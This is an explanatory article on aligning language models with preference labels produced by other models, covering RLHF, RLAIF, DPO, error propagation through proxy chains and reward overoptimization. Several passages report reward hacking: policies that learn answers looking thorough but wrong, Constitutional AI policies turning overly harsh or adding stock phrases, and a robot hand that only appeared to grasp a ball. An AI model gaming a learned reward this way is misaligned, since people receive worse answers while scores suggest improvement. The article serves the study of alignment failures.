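# Aligning AI on labels from a model of human preferences: what is lost and distorted

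## From human judgments to labels made by a model

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give the kind of response people want. It uses preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In the original method, people supply the labels. Now an AI model often supplies them, and a second model learns from them without any person having compared the responses.

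The AI model that supplies the labels, the labelling model, is a proxy for human judgment, so a model trained on its labels is a proxy for a proxy, or a second-order proxy. Errors can enter at both steps. The first gap is the difference between human judgments and the labelling model's labels. The second gap is the difference between those labels and what the trained model learns from them. Researchers have no settled name for this arrangement and write about AI feedback, synthetic preferences or LLM judges (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT).

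### Training on human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned raw language models into chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a first round of fine-tuning and then ranked competing model outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. In the last step, which used no new human labels, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers with higher scores.

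Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow. Answer A is short, gives two likely causes and asks how often the user waters. Answer B is long and neatly formatted, and it confidently gives a lack of magnesium as the cause. A labeller who grows tomatoes picks A.

To learn from that choice, the reward model needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, in which the chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

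P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. It then assigns the labeller's choice, A, a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. After training moves the scores to 1.0 and 0.0, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparisons of this kind reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss.

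Developers then train the policy, which is the field's word for the language model they are aligning. They want a higher expected score, but they also want the policy to stay close to where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses. If the trained policy typically gives its responses ten times the probability that the starting model gave them, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

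Best-of-n is a cruder way to use the same score, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the score, including features that raise it by mistake.

That danger is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well by favoring those that look thorough, since they tend to be good. But once the policy is trained to raise the score, it can learn to give answers that look thorough and are wrong. Researchers use "overoptimization" for the stage at which the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure falls.

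### A model makes the choice

RLHF already puts one learned model, the reward model, between people and the policy. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made this observation in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They also had a model supply some of the labels, and introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for the result.

The team wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. First, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewrites. For the labels, the team wrote 16 principles, part of what it called a constitution. The labelling model received a conversation, one principle drawn at random, and two responses presented as options in a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The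 team used the probabilities the model gave the two options as the label, so a label could be 0.7 against 0.3 instead of 1 against 0. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the team trained the reward model on both sets.

When the labelling model in that experiment reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team got better results by forcing the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent. The confidence of a label therefore affects the trained model, as does which response the label favours. The team also saw Goodhart's law when it trained policies for too long. They became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued,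 and cared for".

A constitution is optional. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, simply instructed a version of Google's PaLM 2 model to say which of two responses was better, in some runs with the kind of detailed guidelines that human annotators get. Their procedure can be run on the tomato question. Judges of this sort lean towards an answer because of its place in the prompt, a bias that Lee and colleagues found mostly in smaller models, so the judge sees the pair twice with the order reversed. Say that it gives A a probability of 0.45 in one order and 0.35 in the other. The average makes the label: 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. The reward model then minimises

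−[0.40 · log σ(d) + 0.60 · log σ(−d)], where d = r(A) − r(B)

and this loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.40, which means d = −0.41. A reward model that fits the label perfectly gives the magnesium answer the higher score, although the gardener chose the other one. The disagreement between gardener and judge belongs to the first gap. If the reward model ends up at d = −0.1 or d = 0.2 instead of −0.41, that discrepancy belongs to the second.

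Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another. In their main experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, and the reward model and policy were both trained from the smallest. Human evaluators liked the resulting policies about as much as policies trained on human labels.

### Other routes from the labels to the policy

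The labelling model can also be a reward model that developers have already trained on human choices. It scores both answers in a pair that no person has judged, and the scores determine the label. Developers then train a new reward model or a policy on the labelled pairs. Unlike a prompted judge, which may never have seen such choices, the labelling model has learned from the same kind of human choices that its labels replace. But it has to generalize from them to new prompts and to responses from newer models.

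Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which kind of labelling model to use. *RewardBench 2* tests how often a judge picks the reference answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on collecting preference data efficiently, found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the prompted judges on that test. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on pairs from SynPref-40M, a largely machine-labelled collection. But in the project's early experiments, using its scores as labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse. The project settled on a prompted judge, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters.

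Lee and colleagues removed the separate reward model to solve a different problem, which is that it becomes "stale" during training. A reward model normally learns from responses that the policy produced before training, and the policy's responses look less like those as it changes. In direct-RLAIF, the judge itself scores every response during training. It assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating under those probabilities, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This avoids relying on a model trained on the policy's old responses, but the judge must now run throughout training. To save computation, Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge.

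Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by algebra. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalised objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

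r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward. For a pair in which A is the chosen answer it reads

−log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

The policy is now also its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward gives the rejected answer a higher score. When the labels are correct, this concentrates training on the pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. But when a label is wrong and the policy had ranked the pair correctly, the update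 is also large and moves the policy in the wrong direction.

DPO needs only a file of labelled pairs, and it works the same way whether a person or a model labelled them. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies a textbook on RLHF, Lambert credits UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels came from GPT-4, with starting the wide use of DPO.

The table sets the four arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Learned models between people and the policy | First gap | Second gap |
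|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model fitted to human choices relabels new pairs, and a new reward model trains on them | Two: the old reward model and the new one | Human choices against the old reward model's verdicts on the new pairs | Those verdicts against the new reward model's scores |
| A prompted judge labels pairs, with or without a constitution, and a reward model trains on them | Two: the judge and the reward model | Human choices against the judge's verdicts | The judge's verdicts against the reward model's scores |
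| A judge scores responses directly during training | One: the judge | Human ratings against the judge's scores | The judge's scores against what the policy has learned to produce |
| DPO on model-labelled pairs | One: the labelling model | Human choices against the labels | The labels against the policy's implicit reward |

With human labels, RLHF has one learned model in that position and DPO has none. The counts for model labels are minimums, because the judge's own training may have involved other learned models. For instance, when Bai and colleagues had the labelling model reason before choosing, they used a model already trained with RLHF.

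Some experiments build such a chain on purpose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the verdicts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as correct. The researchers used these verdicts to create about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and then used those judges to train policies. A labelling model in that role is called a gold reward model or gold-standard judge. Because its verdicts are correct by definition, the first gap is zero. Researchers can measure the second gap as precisely as they like without paying annotators, but they cannot use such an experiment to measure how far the gold model departs from people.

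### Cost, speed and volume

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label from a model cost about 6 cents and a human label about 67 cents. The difference has since grown. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent.

Time matters as much as money, because preference data goes out of date. It works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, and that model changes every few weeks. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor, which runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers often discard much of the early batches, and they must reserve specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A small contract costs around 500,000 dollars. A model can label the same pairs as soon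 as they exist and relabel them under new instructions. Bai and colleagues used a written constitution partly for this reason, since they could change the objective without a new round of human labelling. They added that people can read a short list of principles but cannot summarise tens of thousands of individual choices.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset of 40,476 pairs released by the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently and wrote a short justification, and they had to work without language models. Developers who want millions of pairs can seldom get that many from human annotators.

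According to Lambert, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to supervise training data, and labeling by models took hold only with GPT-4-class models. AI feedback has since become the default. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Two people often disagree about a pair of responses for no consistent reason, while a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

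### Command A

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has published a recipe with numbers. Its *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters and the reward model used to train it. Cohere had found that reward models memorise their data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same pairs, so it trained the reward model in two stages.

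The first stage used about 4 million pairs that Cohere classed as lower quality. An ensemble of several reward models relabelled all of them, and Cohere trained the new reward model on them in a single pass. The second stage used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs, with much smaller batches and less than a tenth of the earlier learning rate. Some of these labels reflected how strongly human annotators had preferred one answer, and others came from ensembles. Where an ensemble contradicted the human annotation, Cohere moved the pair back to the first stage. Cohere gave the highest-quality pairs a fixed label of 0.999, or 0.5 if they were ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and a label of 0.5 to no difference.

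Both stages train the reward model, so the policy learns from these labels only indirectly. Cohere used the reward model to score responses from recent versions of Command A, built preference pairs from the scores, retrained the model and repeated the cycle. It also picked multilingual training examples by best-of-n. For most of the 4 million pairs, at least two learned models therefore separate any human choice from the policy: the ensemble that labelled the pairs and the reward model that learned from those labels. Cohere does not break down the 350,000 pairs by source of label, so the human share of all the labels is unknown, but it cannot exceed about 8 percent if the ensemble relabelled every pair in the first stage.

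At other points, human annotators rated and rewrote responses, and some of their choices trained Command A directly. For programming tasks, Cohere asked annotators about code style to guard "against overfitting to the preferred style of any LLM judge". In the final phase, the company alternated between two kinds of preference training until human ratings stopped improving.

The finished reward model chose the reference answer in 92.7 percent of cases on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark mentioned above. As Wang and colleagues point out, GPT-4 determined the reference answers for some of the hard chat prompts, so part of the score measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

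### What the leading laboratories disclose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 confirm that model-made judgments are part of production training, but they give few numbers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of four Chinese model families: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, against which a judge scores a response. For tasks whose results no program can check, DeepSeek-V4's training combines rubrics with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. GLM-5's developers defined criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, such practices are often only partially documented.

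Human preference data is harder still to trace. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The leading laboratories keep this data private because they see it as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models available as judges, and took this as a sign that specialist labels remain valuable. Job advertisements do not show how many of those labels are preference choices, or how many pairs a model labels for each one a person labels.

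## How errors combine when one model learns from another

When a labelling model misjudges some pairs and a second model learns its labels imperfectly, the two sets of errors can add up or partly cancel, depending on how many there are and which pairs they affect. Simple arithmetic shows how, though its assumptions may not hold for real models.

### Agreement across two layers

Suppose the labelling model agrees with people on a share p of pairs, and the second model agrees with the labelling model on a share q. Each verdict picks one of two responses, so the second model can side with people in two ways. Either neither model departs from the one before it, or both do and the two reversals restore the human choice. If the errors are independent, the second model is as likely to depart from a right label as from a wrong one, and its agreement with people is

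pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.90, this comes to 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A third model that learned from the second and agreed with it on 90 percent of pairs would agree with people on 66 percent.

To drop the assumption of independence, let x be the share of all pairs on which the label is wrong and the second model departs from it. On those pairs it corrects the labelling model. Its other departures, a share of 1 − q − x, are new errors. Its agreement with people is therefore

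p + x − (1 − q − x) = p + q − 1 + 2x

In the example, the second model departs from the labels on 10 percent of pairs. Agreement falls to 0.65 if all of those labels were right (x = 0) and rises to 0.85 if all were wrong (x = 0.10). The second model has higher agreement than the labelling model whenever more than half of the labels it departs from are wrong. If its departures were independent of the labelling model's errors, only a quarter of them would fall on wrong labels, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

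Lee and colleagues reported how often their PaLM 2 labelling models agreed with people, and how often the reward models trained on those labels gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Task and labelling model | Labelling model's agreement with people | Reward model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, largest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
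| Summaries, largest model, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, smallest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Helpful dialogue, largest model | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue, largest model | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Independent errors would produce the fall from 78.0 to 74.2 percent if the reward model matched about 93 percent of the labels. But they cannot explain the two rises, because no value of q up to 1 produces a rise. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different pairs. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tested the labelling models only on pairs that annotators had judged with high confidence. Those pairs are probably easier, which may account for some of the fall but makes the rises harder to attribute to the difference in pairs.

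In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with a reward model trained on its labels, using the same benchmark for both. GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the reference answer on 82.4 percent of RewardBench. They then had GPT-4o label pairs of responses to prompts from a 10,000-example dataset, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. The reward model scored 70.3 percent. It did better than GPT-4o on reasoning problems, with 81.0 percent against 75.1. On difficult chat prompts it scored 37.7 percent, compared with 70.7 for GPT-4o and well below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

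Independent errors could not have caused that last result, because the formula never falls below one half when p and q are both above one half. The reward model must have learned a rule that favors the wrong answer on such prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary training pairs can cause this, since two separately written responses often differ in length, formatting and style, and a reward model can use those differences as a shortcut. To reduce these differences, they have GPT-4o improve the rejected response with as few changes as possible. GPT-4o also scores both responses, so that the reward model learns how much better one is. With these changes and an extra training term that preserves the model's language ability, the average rose to 79.5 percent without any new human labels, though the score on difficult chat reached only 51.1 percent.

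### Selecting for a high score

An agreement rate counts every pair equally, whereas training a policy favours the responses with the highest scores, so a reward model with a higher agreement rate can produce a worse policy. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the short prompt led to the more accurate reward model for summaries, but human evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time.

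Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest way in which selection goes wrong. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had named it regressional Goodhart in a classification of the forms of Goodhart's law. Let X be the true value of a response and let its score be X + Z, where Z is noise. Among responses with a high score, some are good and some are lucky. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the average true value of the responses that score s is

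E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the noise varies as much as the true value, only half of an unusually high score reflects quality. The formula also holds approximately for a non-normal Z that stays within a narrow range.

The same reasoning extends to two layers. Let X be the value of a response to people, X + Z₁ the labelling model's score and S = X + Z₁ + Z₂ the second model's score. Assume that X, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normal with mean zero, and write V, V₁ and V₂ for their variances. For normal variables with mean zero, the expected value of any quantity A given S = s is s · Cov(A, S) / Var(S). Since the noise is unrelated to X, Cov(X, S) is V, and Cov(X + Z₁, S) is V + V₁. Hence

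E[X + Z₁ | S = s] = s · (V + V₁) / (V + V₁ + V₂)

E[X | S = s] = s · V / (V + V₁ + V₂)

Suppose people's scores have a variance of 1, and each model adds independent error with a variance of 0.5. When the second model scores a response at 2, the labelling model will score it at 1.5 on average, and people will score it at 1.0. A developer who checks the second model against the labelling model will therefore find that it scores such responses 0.5 too high on average, when it actually scores them 1.0 higher than people would.

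More labels from the same labelling model help the second model fit that model better, which reduces V₂ but does not change V₁. In the example, about 8 percent of responses score above 2. The table shows what happens to the response at that rank as V₂ shrinks.

| V₂ | Second model's score | Expected score from the labelling model | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
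| 0.25 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.15 |

A score with no error would select a response worth 1.41 at the same rank. Unlimited model labels therefore recover 0.15 of the 0.41 lost to the two gaps. In the last row, the two models agree perfectly, so any test of one against the other would show no error, yet people still value the response at much less than its score.

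Gao and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model and found that more labels led to better results, as judged by that model. They acknowledge that this setup can't show whether humans would also judge the results to be better.

In the formula, value keeps rising as the score rises, but more slowly, so the formula cannot explain the eventual fall in quality seen in overoptimization. Gao and colleagues think this fall happens mainly because policies move towards responses unlike those the reward model has seen, where its score predicts quality less well.

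### What the labels can carry

Information theory seems to offer a stricter limit. Write H for the human choice on a pair, L for the label and S for the second model's verdict. If S depends on H only through L, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; L)

Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose people choose each response in a pair equally often and errors are equally likely in both directions. A label that agrees with people 75 percent of the time then carries 0.19 bits about the human choice, out of a possible 1. A verdict that agrees 70 percent of the time carries 0.12 bits. On this view, copying a label can only lose information about people.

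The theorem is correct, but its condition fails here for two reasons. One is that the second model learns from the whole set of labels, so its prediction for a pair also draws on the labels of thousands of similar pairs and can be more accurate than the pair's own label. The other is that the second model was pretrained on a huge amount of human writing, including arguments, reviews, and questions with good and bad answers. This gives it information about human preferences that doesn't come from the labelling model. The inequality still implies that the second model cannot have more information about people than the labels and its pretraining data contain together, but that is a much looser limit.

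Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much more accurate a model can be than the labels it learns from. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels. They also trained the larger models on correct labels to set a ceiling, then measured how much of the gap between the small model's accuracy and this ceiling the larger model closed. On 22 language tasks, the larger models closed more than 20 percent of the gap even with labels from the weakest models, and the largest often closed more than 50 percent.

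One of their tasks matches the arrangement discussed here. The team trained small reward models on the human comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, then had them label pairs for larger ones. The larger models usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap between the small models' accuracy and the accuracy they would have reached if trained directly on the human comparisons. For example, if those two accuracies were 65 and 75 percent, the larger model would reach 66 percent. Adding reward models of intermediate size to the chain, each learning from the one before, did not help on this task, although it had helped with chess puzzles.

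Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for future superhuman models, because current models have already seen examples of human-level performance in their pretraining text. That exposure is an advantage for a developer who wants a model to match ordinary human preferences. But the models they trained were larger than the models that produced the labels, whereas in AI feedback the labelling model is often the larger one, as it was for Lee and colleagues. A smaller model has less knowledge of its own with which to correct the labels.

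### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Two labelling models can agree with people equally often and still have very different effects. Suppose that people are unanimous on every pair and that a labelling model reverses a quarter of their choices at random. For any recognisable kind of pair, three quarters of the labels still favour the response people prefer. Given enough pairs, a reward model trained on these labels learns a score difference d of 1.10 in favour of that response, since σ(1.10) = 0.75. The reward model then agrees with people on every pair, although it agrees with the labelling model on only 75 percent of them.

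Now suppose that another labelling model always prefers the longer, neater answer, and that this answer is worse in a quarter of the pairs. It would choose the magnesium answer to the tomato question every time. With enough labels, a reward model will learn this pattern. It will then agree with the labelling model 100 percent of the time and with people 75 percent of the time. Extra labels removed the random errors in the earlier case, but here they teach the reward model the systematic errors more thoroughly.

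Distillation can thus smooth the labels, so that the second model learns their pattern without the scatter around it. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) reports this effect in general distillation from models such as LLMs, though not in reward models. The student models tended to converge on the cleaner labels, and could use what they had learned to improve noisy ones.

Smoothing may also explain why the reward model did better than the smallest PaLM 2 labelling model. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses, that labelling model chose the response in the same position in 56 percent of pairs. A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot reproduce this position bias.

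In the two-layer model of selection, smoothing means that Z₂ partly cancels Z₁. If 2 · Cov(Z₁, Z₂) is below −V₂, the second score follows human value more closely than the labelling model's score does. With the earlier variances, the covariance must be below −0.25. A smaller second gap can then make the second score less accurate, because fitting the labels more closely also restores the errors that the second model had been correcting.

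Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the reward-modelling task. When the second model was much larger than the labelling model, its accuracy on human choices often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. They expect that, with unlimited data, simple training on the labels would lead the second model to imitate the labelling model perfectly. They also found that, in many cases, the second model agreed with the labelling model more often than the labelling model was right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong labels. In the example with p = 0.75 and q = 0.90, the two models share an error on at least 15 percent of pairs.

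How much a second model can correct therefore depends on whether it knows things that the labelling model does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a model with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by training on labels that are 70 percent accurate. On questions with two possible answers, such a model might disagree with 15 percent of the labels, correcting 10 percent of all labels and introducing errors in 5 percent. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a theory in which the improvement grows with the disagreement between the two models. For pairwise choices, disagreement only sets a maximum, because the improvement equals the share of labels the second model disagrees with minus twice the share where it introduces an error. A second model with the same blind spots as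 the labelling model can therefore disagree with it often and gain nothing.

### Which errors more data removes

Lambert's rule of thumb about noisy human labels and biased model labels is not a measured result, but a small calculation shows what would follow from it. Suppose that a developer wants to estimate how much people value detail in an answer. Human labels are right on average but have a variance of 1. Model labels have a variance of only 0.1 but are off by 0.3 on average. The expected squared error of an average over n labels is the squared bias plus the variance divided by n:

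human labels: 1/n

model labels: 0.09 + 0.1/n

With four labels of each kind, the human error is 0.25 and the model error is 0.115. With ten of each, the errors are equal, and with a hundred, the human error is 0.01 and the model error is 0.091. The model error never falls below 0.09, however many labels are used. But if a hundred model labels cost as much as one human label, model labels give a lower error for the same money until the budget covers twelve human labels.

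One result from Lee and colleagues is consistent with low noise in the model's labels. They sampled several written rationales for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preferences. Using 16 samples instead of 4 changed agreement with people by no more than 0.4 percentage points, and every averaged version agreed with people less often than a single rationale written without random sampling. If chance variation between rationales had caused much of the disagreement, averaging more of them should have raised agreement. The remaining disagreement could come from the model's fixed tendencies, but it could also come from noise in the human choices, since earlier research had put agreement between annotators on that dataset at 73 to 77 percent.

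Developers can also average over different labelling models, as Cohere did when an ensemble relabelled its 4 million pairs. Liu and colleagues describe averaging over reward models as a way to make a policy less sensitive to the peculiar errors of any one of them. Suppose that each of M models has error variance v and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The average then has error variance

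v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.68v, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.604v. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.6v, because that part comes from errors the models share, such as a bias toward long answers. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason why results from experiments with a gold model might not carry over to people. A developer needs human judgments on at least some of the same pairs to measure the shared error.

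## What happens when training pushes hard against the learned score

To find when overoptimization begins, researchers need to judge the policy's responses by a separate standard at many points during training. Most experiments use a gold reward model for this instead of people.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" scores. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10 percent for testing, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. These smaller models are second-order proxies because they approximate a model that itself approximates human preferences.

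The team then optimized against each smaller model, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten responses and 5.9 for a thousand. The gold score at first rose with the smaller model's score, but later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

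Two formulas fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how fast the damage builds up. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which the rest of this discussion calls λ. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

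### Where the gold score peaks

The peak lies where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), and the gain there is α²/(4β)

The gain is back to zero at d = α/β. That is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β · e^(α/β − 1)

Here the gain returns to zero at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

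In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β was smaller for larger ones. Because β appears in an exponent, a small change in β moves the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

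Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest score any method could reach at a given KL divergence. In their tests on summaries and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while two reinforcement learning algorithms and DPO fell well short of it. DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization, and its quality also declines at high KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

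### What the gold score cannot show

These curves measure only the second gap, because a gold model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since a mismatch between the labels and what people want can also cause overoptimization. They give the example of a robot hand in an earlier project that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

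The gap between the gold score and the value to people, which such a curve leaves out, could change the advice a developer takes from it. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 describe the gold score under best-of-n, and that the gold model's own errors reduce the value to people at every distance, and by more at greater distances. The value to people might then follow the same formula with α = 0.8 and β = 0.3. These numbers are invented to show the direction of the effect.

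| Responses drawn | KL divergence | Gain in gold score | Gain in value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 | −0.17 |

A developer who followed the gold score would draw 147 responses, but people would be happier with about 15. At 10,000 responses, people would prefer the starting policy, even though the gold score would still show most of its gain.

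### Why a weaker penalty magnifies errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out how an error in the score affects a policy trained as far as the KL penalty allows. They start from the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ). Let the learned score be the true score plus an error N. Then exp(r/λ) splits into two factors, and

policy trained on the learned score ∝ policy trained on the true score · exp(N/λ)

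If the learned score overrates a response by 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the response is e², or about 7.4, times too likely compared with one whose score is correct. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Halving λ squares the factor. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss of true reward depends on this same exponential term, so the gap between the learned score and real quality widens quickly when a developer relaxes the penalty by lowering λ.

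With two layers, the errors in the score add, so their effects on probability multiply. If the labelling model overrates the magnesium answer by 0.3 and the second model overrates it by a further 0.2, then at λ = 0.1 the factors are 20 and 7.4, or 148 combined. An experiment that treats the labelling model's scores as correct would detect only the factor of 7.4.

A KL penalty can only limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence. They suspect this result depends on their training settings.

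### How much more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. A developer who has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K can then gain, on average, at most

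σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

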